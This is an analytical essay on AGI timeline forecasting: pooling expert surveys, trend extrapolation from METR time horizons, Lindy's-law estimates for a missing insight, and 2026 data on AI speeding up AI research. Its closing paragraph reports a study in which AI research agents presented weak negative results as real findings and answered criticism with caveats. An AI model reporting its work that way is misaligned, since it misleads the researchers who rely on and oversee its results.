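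Academics also have a stake in the answer. Few universities can afford to train the largest models, and a researcher who works on planning or logic has more to offer if scaling fails. In the AAAI report's chapter on hype, 74% of respondents agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research, which may reflect accurate judgment, resentment or both. Funding for the field has also collapsed several times after earlier promises failed, and the report says that researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag the technology by a year or two.

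In the academics' favour, they work on many problems besides language, and may know better than a chatbot company which of those have seen little progress. They are also not reliably pessimistic as a group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers optimistic about the field.

Forecasters on prediction platforms have less of a professional stake in the answer than researchers do, and more practice with probabilities. But they choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon are probably more eager to forecast it. Many of them also read the same few writers.

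No group has a record of forecasting AGI, because AGI hasn't happened. Practice on elections or a career in machine learning may help, but nobody knows how much. A majority of those who answered the AAAI questions on hype wanted a public repository of predictions about AI, which would at least show who does better over shorter periods. (The chapter gives the majority as 59%, though its two components, 40% and 29%, add up to 69%.)

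### Pooling without double counting

Suppose three people start from even odds and each arrive at 70%, or 7 to 3. If each had separate evidence, a forecaster should multiply their odds together, which gives about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If all three had based their estimates on the same article, the right answer would still be 70%.

Few people work on AI forecasting, so their estimates are only partly independent. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on deep learning, commented on Patel's essay. The believer in that essay also cites laboratory researchers' confidence about generating training data, so averaging Patel's odds with those of laboratory staff counts some of the staff's confidence twice.

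A standard formula gives a rough correction. If n people are equally well informed and the correlation between their errors is ρ, together they are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

independent people. For the three at 70%, a correlation of 0.8 gives about 1.15 independent people and a pooled probability of 73%, far from 93%. With a correlation of 0.3, all 475 AAAI respondents are worth 3.3 independent people, and so are 160 of them. However large the crowd, it can't be worth more than 1/ρ. The AAAI survey deserves more weight than one podcaster, but nothing like 475 times as much.

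It is safer to give weights to groups than to heads. Before that, the forecaster has to translate each source into the same claim. Take the claim that current methods, with ordinary refinement, are enough for AGI, and suppose the forecaster makes these judgements:

- The AAAI survey implies about 30% for bare scaling, which becomes 40% once refinement counts.
- Hassabis's slight lean towards new breakthroughs becomes 45%.
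- Patel's 70% becomes 78% without the 2040 deadline.
- Manifold's 44% for a transformer as the first AGI stays at 44%, on the assumption that its two biases, from conditioning on arrival and from rival methods that win first, roughly cancel out.

Patel and the Manifold traders are both outside forecasters, so they share one group, with an average of 61%. Equal weights for academics, laboratory staff and outside forecasters give (40 + 45 + 61)/3, or about 49%. Putting half the weight on the academics lowers this to between 46% and 47%, and putting half on the outsiders raises it to 52%. The translation of the AAAI survey matters more than the weights, since keeping the survey at 16%, the bottom of its range, lowers the equal-weight result to 41%.

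The 95% from Metaculus should be left out of this average because it is the probability that the first AGI uses deep learning, not the probability that current methods are enough. It can serve only as an upper bound on w, and only if we assume that deep learning produces the first AGI whenever current methods are enough.

Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. For the three group values above, this also gives 49%, but the choice of method matters when someone is nearly certain. If one person says 50% and another says 1%, which may be close to LeCun's view of language models, averaging the probabilities gives about 26% and averaging the log odds gives about 9%. A single confident sceptic can therefore lower the log-odds result a lot, which is reasonable only if the confidence comes from knowledge the others lack.

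The pooled number can also hide how much the experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. Experts are unlikely to agree more closely on w, which lacks that question's clear test and fixed deadline, so a forecaster should run the two-branch formula with values well below and well above 49%, such as 30% and 70%.

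## Finding the unstated probability in trend-based forecasts

Since 2025, many forecasters have extended a trend in past results instead of choosing a value of w. They most often use the time horizons that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures for each new system. A METR time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds on about half the tasks that take an expert five hours. (The effective horizon length in Cotra's model is a different quantity.) These forecasts still depend on whether current methods are enough. Forecasters make an assumption about this when they extend the trend, without stating it, and a reader can often work out the range of w it implies.

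### From time horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most elaborate forecast of this kind. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. The user enters the current time horizon, how fast it is doubling, and the horizon an automated coder would need. The model converts that requirement into effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. It projects effective compute forward from estimates of chips, staff and the help AI developers get from AI. The predicted arrival date is when the projection reaches the requirement. Repeating this with many parameter values produces a distribution over dates.

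Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years. Those two horizons are about ten doublings apart, which is nearly five years at 170 days per doubling. The median guess in this version of the model was a horizon of around 125 years, far longer than METR could test.

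The model's users also have to decide whether each doubling is easier than the last. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland think so, because they expect AI eventually to beat people at tasks of any length, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that a superhuman coder only needs a horizon longer than anything one person could achieve in a lifetime. If every doubling takes equally long and his other settings are unchanged, Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moves five years later, to 2034. If he also uses the shorter doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date moves back to 2030. Thomas Kwa complains in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this one parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

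The AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts twice in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August the project conceded that relying on time horizons had huge weaknesses and added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on the revenue of the leading AI company and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to 20. He assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

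All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement gives some protection against a mistake in any one method, though the project admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. But it provides almost no evidence about w, because if language models lack something essential, horizons, revenue and uplift could all rise for years and then level off together.

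### Where the doubt about methods goes

The model has no parameter for the possibility that current methods lack a necessary insight. The AI Futures Project lists "Can the current paradigm scale to AGI?" among the questions that each forecaster has to settle by intuition, but the model is built as if the answer is yes. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default, so enough effective compute always automates all coding. If the curve levelled off at 95%, the automated coder would never arrive. The AI Futures Project defends the higher ceiling by arguing that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That is a reasonable belief about AI in general, but it leaves open whether AI built with current methods will.

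The forecasters therefore account for doubt about methods afterwards, by adjusting the model's output by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has supports some such adjustment. METR's series starts in early 2019, so at the end of 2025 it had run for nearly seven years, and the rule supported extending it to about the end of 2032. Both of Lifland's medians fall before that date, but both of his 90th percentiles fall decades after it.

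The August adjustment by Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, is easier to work backwards from because he gave probabilities for fixed dates. With his settings, the model puts the automated coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Suppose he was mixing the model's curve M(t) with a slower curve R(t) for the cases where the model is wrong, and let m be the weight on the model:

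stated forecast = m·M(t) + (1 − m)·R(t)

If R were zero in 2030, m would be 0.60/0.70, or about 86%, which is its highest possible value. Lower values of m fit if R is higher. For example, m could be 80%, with R at 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035, or it could be 50%, with R at 50% by 2030 and 70% by 2035. With these numbers, Halstead's confidence in the trend can be at most about 86%, but there is no useful minimum.

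Before August, the project's members had not agreed on whether their forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown, so a doubter's reasons might have included regulation. They now forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Halstead's ten points should therefore be mostly technical doubt, but they cover more than missing insights. He also worries that unreliable or misaligned AI may hold back coding gains, and that the model may have flaws nobody has noticed.

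A long-range forecast gives a different kind of limit. Kokotajlo left a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. In the two-branch formula, the worlds where an insight is missing and nobody has found a way round it by then can make up at most that 6%. This gives:

1 − w ≤ (1 − F) / (1 − B)

F is the stated probability of arrival by 2050, w is the probability that current methods are enough, and B is the chance of arrival by 2050 if an insight is missing. If B is 50%, w must be at least 88%, but the minimum falls to 70% if B is 80%.

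Kokotajlo has reasons to set B high. He finds two limitations of current systems especially plausible: they learn little from experience after training, and they need far more data than people do. He wouldn't be surprised if progress so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level, but he also thinks it plausible that both problems will be solved within a few years. He doubts that automating AI research requires solving them, because a company could pool what its whole fleet of AI agents learns, keep notes in huge file systems and update the models regularly. Once those systems have sped up research, he expects the remaining insights to follow soon. His w would therefore be higher for automating AI research than for matching people at everything.

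### Greenblatt's two forecasts

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would be capable of fully automating AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. Time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically, but he had thought much faster progress was plausible that year. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

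At that rate, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years. To get there by the start of 2028, the length of tasks AI can do would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. He then expected it to take about two more years before AI could do all research engineering, and another three to 18 months before it could do all AI research. Because of these delays, he thought most of the ways to reach full automation before the start of 2028 involved a fairly large breakthrough that broke the trend, rather than steady progress with mostly known approaches.

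Greenblatt's remark is about the earliest arrivals, for which the trend is too slow, so it doesn't imply that he thought current methods would probably fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that w is 80%, that current methods have a 2% chance of succeeding by 2028 if they are enough, and that a breakthrough has a 5% chance of producing full automation by then whether or not they are enough. Breakthroughs would account for about three-quarters of the early arrivals, even though current methods would very probably have worked eventually. On the platforms, an early deadline usually favours current methods, but it favours breakthroughs when it falls before the trend can reach the required capability.

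In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his estimate for the end of 2028, practically the same deadline, to a bit below 30%. He distinguishes two milestones. He gives 30% to parity, when a company would be better off firing everyone working on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. He gives perhaps 26% to full automation, when firing them would slow the work by only about 5%. The earlier 15% should be compared with this 26%.

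The increase came mostly from AI doing better than he expected on large programming tasks that are easy to check. He also expected a big increase in training computation in 2026 and more gains from better harnesses. None of these is a new method, so he seems to have become more optimistic about known approaches. But we can't be confident that the increase reflects a higher w. If the chance of an early breakthrough is negligible, 15% could be a w of 75% multiplied by a 20% chance that current methods succeed in time. Raising the 20% to 35% while keeping w at 75% gives 26%.

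Greenblatt's forecasts do set a minimum for w. Even if current methods were certain to succeed by the deadline whenever they are enough, the total could not exceed w + (1 − w)·B, so:

w ≥ (F − B) / (1 − B)

With F at 26% and B at 5%, w must be at least 22%. His median date for parity, early 2031, gives a higher minimum. If a missing insight had only a 10% chance of being found and put to use by then, w for parity would have to be at least 44%. It could be far higher, because the formula assumes that current methods, if adequate, would reach parity by that date.

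### Two readings of a trend

These calculations assume that if the trend reaches transformative AI, current methods will have been enough. This is only one way to read a trend. On this fixed-methods reading, a forecaster who extends the trend is betting that today's methods will keep it going, so the weight on the trend is roughly w.

On the steady-innovation reading, the trend line already includes the effects of earlier changes in method. Since 2019, companies have started training chatbots on human ratings, then training models to reason and act as agents, and have also let models use more computation while answering. Extending the line assumes only that people will keep finding such methods at the same rate. Alexander goes further and argues that even a new paradigm would probably continue the trend.

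The choice of reading can greatly change the inferred w, so forecasters who disagree about whether current methods are enough could publish the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the trend an 80% chance of lasting until AI research is automated. On the fixed-methods reading, w is about 80%. On the steady-innovation reading, w might be 50%, with a 60% chance that a necessary insight arrives on schedule if one is missing, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

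Kwa's account of what would make progress hit a wall fits the steady-innovation reading. His model for METR has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, and uses no time horizons. It assumes that software efficiency is growing about fivefold a year at the start of 2026, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. He uses "wall" to mean, roughly, that growth in computing and staff slows around 2030, nobody makes an architectural breakthrough, and the companies find nothing new worth scaling. He notes that they have already scaled four things in turn and that one or two more could keep progress going. On this account, a new idea could help prevent a wall, so a forecast without a wall doesn't imply that no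 new idea is needed.

The inferred w also depends on whether a forecaster counts reasoning training, which applied an old technique to language models, as ordinary refinement or as a discovery.

The two readings imply different outcomes for a period in which nobody introduces a new method. If current methods are enough to sustain the trend, horizons should keep growing as long as effective compute does. If the trend depends on innovation, growth should slow as the latest method yields smaller gains, then recover when the next one arrives. The recent speed-up may offer a test. Kokotajlo's preferred explanation is that companies began to scale up reinforcement learning rapidly in 2024. They can't continue at that pace once it takes up most of their training computation, so he expected horizon growth to fall back towards its long-run average. Greenblatt also thought in 2025 that the data were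 consistent with a one-time bump from OpenAI's o3 model.

If the rate fell well below its average while computing kept growing as fast as before, that would be good evidence for the steady-innovation reading. Several years at the old rate with no addition to the list of things being scaled would be good evidence for the other reading. A return to the average alone would not settle the question, because a series of innovations produced that average.

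A company could test more directly whether the trend depended on reasoning training. It could train a model with 2022 methods and far more computation, then see whether the model reaches the horizons of a later reasoning model. If it did, the old methods could have continued the trend, only at a higher price. If its horizon levelled off, the trend would have needed reasoning training. Such a run would be expensive and produce an inferior product, so companies have little reason to try it at full scale.

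Another clue is whether all the abilities that AI research needs are improving at similar rates. Greenblatt reports that models' judgement and taste, such as choosing a sensible experiment, are improving substantially more slowly than their ability to act as agents. One explanation he offers is that judgement comes mainly from the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, where progress is perhaps two or three times slower than it is overall. If so, a horizon trend measured on programming tasks depends heavily on reinforcement learning, and anyone who extends it to all of AI research assumes either that slow progress in judgement will be enough or that somebody will find a way to speed it up.

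METR's data may not be useful for telling the readings apart for much longer. Longer tasks cost exponentially more to build and to test on people, and Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less stopped measuring horizons by 2027. He also raised the possibility of modelling new paradigms as a yearly chance that the slope changes. That would at least replace the unstated assumption about innovation with a number that others could dispute.

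### The bend around 2030

Both readings become less favourable if growth in computing slows, as these forecasters expect. The AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as possible limits. In both 2025 and 2026, Greenblatt expected the slowdown to begin around 2029. He saw early signs of it in the supply of memory chips. In Kwa's model for METR, computing grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Annual growth then drops to twofold in 2030 and declines gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year afterwards.

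Suppose that current methods are enough but nobody knows how much effective compute they need. A forecaster might spread the probability evenly over the possible amounts, with ten percentage points for each factor of ten. If computing grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, effective compute grows 13-fold, or by 1.1 powers of ten, and the forecast gains 11 points a year. If computing later grows only 1.25-fold a year and software efficiency twofold, effective compute grows 2.5-fold, or by 0.4 powers of ten, and the curve F(t) flattens to a rise of 4 points a year.

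Software progress would probably slow too, because researchers need computers for their experiments. In Kwa's model, research output depends on both labour and computing. With his parameters at the middle of their ranges and the degree of automation held constant, output multiplies by about 2.2 a year before 2029, 1.6 around 2030 and 1.2 by 2058. This also affects the steady-innovation reading, because if ideas come from staff and experiments, and both are growing more slowly, forecasters can't count on new ideas arriving at the old rate.

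Automation could offset much of the slowdown. If AI is doing most of the research by 2030, the number of human researchers matters less. In most of Kwa's simulations, AI automates 99% of AI research by the early to middle 2030s despite the slower growth in computing. The slowdown therefore matters most if current methods have turned out to be weaker than expected.

Halstead's probabilities already imply that the automated coder's yearly chance of arriving, given that it hasn't yet, falls after January 2030. His 60% for mid-August 2026 to January 2030 implies an average of about 24% a year. Over the next five years his forecast rises from 60% to 80%. That is half of the remaining 40%, which works out to only about 13% a year. The model's unadjusted figures also fall, from about 30% a year to about 20%. Slower growth in computing can't be the only cause, because if the coder hasn't arrived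 by 2030, it is also more likely that the requirement was high or the trend had failed.

The same sorting applies to w, the probability that current methods are enough. Suppose w is 70% today, and that by 2030 current methods would have succeeded in half of the worlds where they are enough, while a new insight would have succeeded in a tenth of the others. Then in 35% of all worlds current methods are enough but have not yet succeeded, and in 27% a new insight is needed but has not yet succeeded. If there is no transformative AI by 2030, the probability that current methods are enough therefore falls to 56%. A forecaster who simply extends today's line past that date leaves out both this drop and the slower growth in computing.

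## Estimating how long a missing insight would take

Trends in computing and time horizons are little help in estimating B(t), the chance that transformative AI arrives by year t if an insight is missing. Someone has to have the idea, engineers have to turn it into a working system, and AI may speed up both steps. The wait for the idea is the hardest part to estimate, and the simplest way to start is to ignore any help from AI.

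### The wait for the idea

In his Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a situation will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By this rule, the next advance as big as the transformer is about nine years away, and the next as big as modern deep learning is about 16 years away. The AI Futures Project applies the same rule to trends.

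The rule follows from the assumption that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the last advance came a years ago and the next comes within t years, the whole gap lasts at most a + t years, so at least a/(a + t) of it has passed. The probability of that is:

P(next advance within t years) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

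| Size of the next advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% column. He argues that even someone who is sure AGI needs another paradigm should see a one-in-four chance of getting it within three to five years, about as long as believers in language models expect to wait for AGI. But this compares an optimistic estimate for the sceptics with a typical one for the believers. The sceptics' median is still nine or 16 years, and their 90th percentile falls in the next century.

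The estimate depends heavily on which past advance the forecaster picks. For other advances on Alexander's list, Lindy's law gives medians of two years (chain of thought), four years (chatbots trained on human ratings) and 59 years (the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early network with several layers). To choose among them, a forecaster has to judge how big the missing insight is. LeCun accepts deep learning but not language models, so nine years fits his position better than 16. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which suggests 16 years or more.

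Today may also not be a random point in the gap between paradigms. People ask about the next paradigm because the last one made AI famous. If they tend to ask early in the gap, the remaining wait will usually be longer than the time that has already passed.

### More than one data point

A common complaint about Lindy's law is that it extrapolates from a single event. The same reasoning can use several. Assume that advances arrive at a steady average rate, and that we know nothing about this rate except what the past advances reveal. If a forecaster counts k advances and the earliest came s years ago, the formula becomes:

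P(next advance within t years) = 1 − [s/(s + t)]^k

With k = 1, this gives Lindy's law again. The table includes only advances at least as big as the transformer and dates the first neural networks to 1955.

| Advances counted | Years since the earliest | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| The above and deep learning | 16 | 2.5 years | 7 years | 35 years |
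| The above and multi-layer perceptron | 59 | 6 years | 15 years | 68 years |
| The above and first neural networks | 71 | 5 years | 13 years | 55 years |

The median stays between seven and 15 years, so the single data point matters less than the complaint implies. The late tail is more sensitive, since adding one event lowers the 90th percentile from 81 years to 35. However, the table's figures depend on which advances Alexander lists, and the list omits backpropagation, which became popular in the 1980s and which other people count as a major advance.

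Lindy's law would have badly underestimated one of the waits on his list. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a median of nine more years. The next entry, modern deep learning, came in 2010, 34 years later. Under the rule, a wait at least that long had a 21% chance, so the miss doesn't refute it, but forecasters should take the possibility of a very long wait seriously.

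### A constant hazard rate

The hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If a forecaster thinks it is a known constant h, then:

P(next advance within t years) = 1 − e^(−ht)

If the hazard is a constant h per year, the median wait is about 0.69/h years. A hazard of 7.7% a year gives a median of nine years, the same as Lindy's law gives for the transformer. The 25th percentile is also similar, at 3.7 years compared with three under Lindy's law. But the 90th percentile is only 30 years, compared with 81 under Lindy's law.

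The tails differ because, under Lindy's law, a forecaster learns from waiting. Its hazard, 1/(a + t), starts at 11% a year when a is nine and falls to under 6% after nine more years without an advance. A forecaster who doesn't know how often advances come should treat a long wait as some evidence that they are rare. A constant hazard would suit someone who already knew the rate and could put the wait down to bad luck, but nobody knows AI research that well.

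History gives a rough idea of the rate. Since deep learning arrived in 2010, there has been one advance as big as the transformer in 16 years. Since 1955 there have been three in 71 years, or one every 24 years. A hazard of 1/15 a year is therefore a reasonable round estimate, though slightly high, and it gives a median wait of 10.4 years.

But the next big advance may not supply what current methods lack. If only half of such advances would, the hazard falls from 1/15 to 1/30 a year and the median doubles to about 21 years. More than one insight may also be missing, since Hassabis speaks of "one or two more" innovations and LeCun of a few. If transformative AI needs two insights, each with the original hazard of 1/15, the median is 25 years if researchers can't look for the second until they have the first, and 18 years if they can look for both at once.

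### More researchers and harder problems

Applying Lindy's law to calendar years ignores the large growth in the number of AI researchers. If that number doubles every three years, the next 2.7 years will contain as many researcher-years as the past nine, so applying the law to researcher-years instead cuts the median wait from nine years to 2.7.

On the other hand, researchers may have found the easiest ideas first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. In the example, the median would return to nine years only if the next advance took eight times as much work as the last one.

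Alexander thinks the two effects usually cancel out, leaving the time between advances about constant. He calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound" on the wait because AI research has grown unusually fast and AI will soon contribute to it. That claim is too strong, because funding for AI has collapsed before, growth in staff can't continue at this pace for long, and the missing insight may be a bigger advance than the transformer.

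He also has a more optimistic argument, which doesn't depend on Lindy's law. Companies won't risk money on new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, they will spend a few months trying existing proposals, find one that works, and resume progress. The wait after scaling failed would then be close to zero. This is possible, since few people in 2017 knew how important the transformer would be, and the next such idea may already be in a paper that hardly anyone has read. But the argument assumes that one of the existing proposals will work. If none does, companies would only begin a serious search once scaling had failed, and investors might lose interest before it succeeded.

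### From the idea to a working system

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, which Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten describes as the transformer's first commercial success. He expects a shorter delay next time, because companies spent most of those five years scaling up, which they have already done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could soon give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

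Companies would also keep much of their software for spreading a training run over thousands of chips, saving its progress and finding faults, along with engineers who know how to use it. Even without these advantages, language models developed quickly. In 2018 they were the subject of a few papers, and no AI could pass a school science test for 14-year-olds. By 2025, they could write proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

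This history is of limited help in dating transformative AI. If language models do lead to it, the process has already taken more than eight years and isn't over. If they don't, they show how much a new method can achieve in seven years, but not how long the right one would take to reach transformative AI. Counting from the invention of backpropagation gives a much longer delay, since deep learning's first great successes came around four decades later. Researchers lacked enough computing power or data for much of that time, which supports Alexander's point, provided the next method can use the computers and data that companies have now.

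A new method may not be able to make good use of existing chips and data. Today's AI chips are best at doing many multiplications in parallel, so a method made of many small steps in sequence would run slowly on them. A system that keeps learning after training might need a separate copy of the model for each customer, which would make it more expensive to run. Language models could learn from the web, but a method that learns from robots, or from projects lasting months, would need data that nobody has collected.

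Engineers would also have to learn how to train the new system. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and the rest on final training runs. Results from many of those experiments would be useless for a very different method.

New ideas may also look worse in small tests than they are. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. They illustrate this with an extreme case:

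C = min(A, T) × T

When training computation, rather than the quality of the algorithm, limits a model's capability, a better algorithm adds nothing until computation catches up. If the missing insight is an algorithm of this kind, researchers could try it on a small model, see no benefit and drop it. Today's larger computers make that mistake less likely than it was in 2017, but only if someone is willing to pay for a large test of an unproven idea.

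A fixed lag of L years simply moves the curve later, so B(t) is the chance of having the idea by year t − L. With Lindy's law, the chance of transformative AI within ten years becomes:

| Lag after the idea | Transformer-sized insight missing | Deep-learning-sized insight missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| 2 years | 47% | 33% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 9 years | 10% | 6% |

The 30% used for B in the earlier examples is midway between the two figures for a five-year lag. The choice between two years and nine matters more here than whether the missing insight is as big as the transformer or as big as deep learning, although forecasters usually argue about its size.

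### Help from AI that falls short

If current methods aren't enough for transformative AI, they may still produce systems that help researchers find the missing idea. A simple way to model this is to raise the hazard rate from some future date. Suppose the hazard is 1/15 a year for four years, then triples to 1/5 because AI has become a capable research assistant. The median wait is the time at which the yearly hazards add up to 0.69. The first four years contribute 4/15, or 0.27, and the rest takes 2.1 years at the higher rate. The median is therefore 6.1 years, compared with 10.4 if the hazard stayed at 1/15.

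The 90th percentile falls even more, from 35 years to 14. The 25th percentile hardly changes, because most of that wait is over before AI starts to help. However much AI helped after year four, the median could not fall below four years. If the tripling started in year eight instead, the median would be 8.8 years.

One reason to doubt a tripling is that research involves more than thinking and programming. If AI speeds up part of a process, the rest soon takes most of the time, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. With f for the share of the work that AI speeds up and m for how many times faster it does that share:

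Overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/m]

If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish, even an AI that did the rest of their work instantly would only double their pace. An AI that works ten times faster than they do would have to take over about 74% of the work to triple it. Anthropic has already met a version of this problem. As its AI model, Claude, wrote more of the company's code, the people who had to review that code became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

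More chips would let companies run more experiments, but chips are expensive and other projects compete for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves open how well research labour and experimental computing can replace each other, because the one attempt it cites to measure this was inconclusive.

The other objection applies only if an insight is missing. The ability that current methods lack may be the one a system needs to find that insight. If models can't learn from long experience or judge which odd result is worth pursuing, a million copies may have the same difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at the kinds of research a computer can check, such as making a model cheaper to run, while remaining less effective at major breakthroughs. They also describe how such progress could stall. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computation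 and AI nearly eliminates the computation one of them needs, the total falls only by about half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing.

They don't rule out a narrow AI system finding the missing insight by luck. While optimizing its score on a benchmark, it might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning in use, which is close to what many sceptics say is missing. If an insight is hard to think of but easy to test, AI could find it by trying a great many ideas.

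The objection at least means that forecasters shouldn't use the same speed-up for both branches. Suppose someone expects AI to make research five times faster by year four if current methods are enough, but only 1.5 times faster if they aren't. If the two cases are equally likely, the average speed-up is 3.25. The missing-insight branch should use 1.5, which gives a median wait of 8.3 years. Using the average instead would give about six years.

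### The evidence from 2026

AI companies have better data than anyone else on how much AI helps their researchers. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring the speedup takes evidence from inside the companies. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on what the companies choose to measure and publish.

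In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI that works with no human in the loop. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, where Claude at least does large pieces of work under close direction, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 AI agents ran on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

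Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This is a sensible way to find out who does the work, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, if people spend a lot of time checking the results.

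Anthropic's own estimate is more cautious than the index. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic has reasons to advertise its product and to reassure regulators, so it is hard to tell which way its estimate would be biased. If the estimate is right, the tripling in the example would be a large change from the present.

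Cunningham and colleagues credit Tom Davidson with an early formal model, from 2023, of how AI progress could take off. They ask whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to sustain itself. Better AI adds to research effort, which improves algorithms, which produce better AI. If this feedback is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and the supply of chips stop growing. They estimate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of a model's overall ability, to raise research productivity by about 15%. A point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

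Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point actually raised productivity. Anthropic's best model gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity had only doubled, each point would have raised it by a little over 4%. In either case, the loop was below their threshold in this period, though they believe it is getting stronger.

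Feedback below the threshold still speeds up research, but only up to a limit. The calculation also treats research as a single activity, while most of the self-reported gain comes from engineering. Programming four times as fast doesn't necessarily make an engineer four times as likely to think of an idea as important as the transformer.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to that. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

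The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents proposed directions much like those the original authors had taken, so their initial ideas weren't the main problem. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

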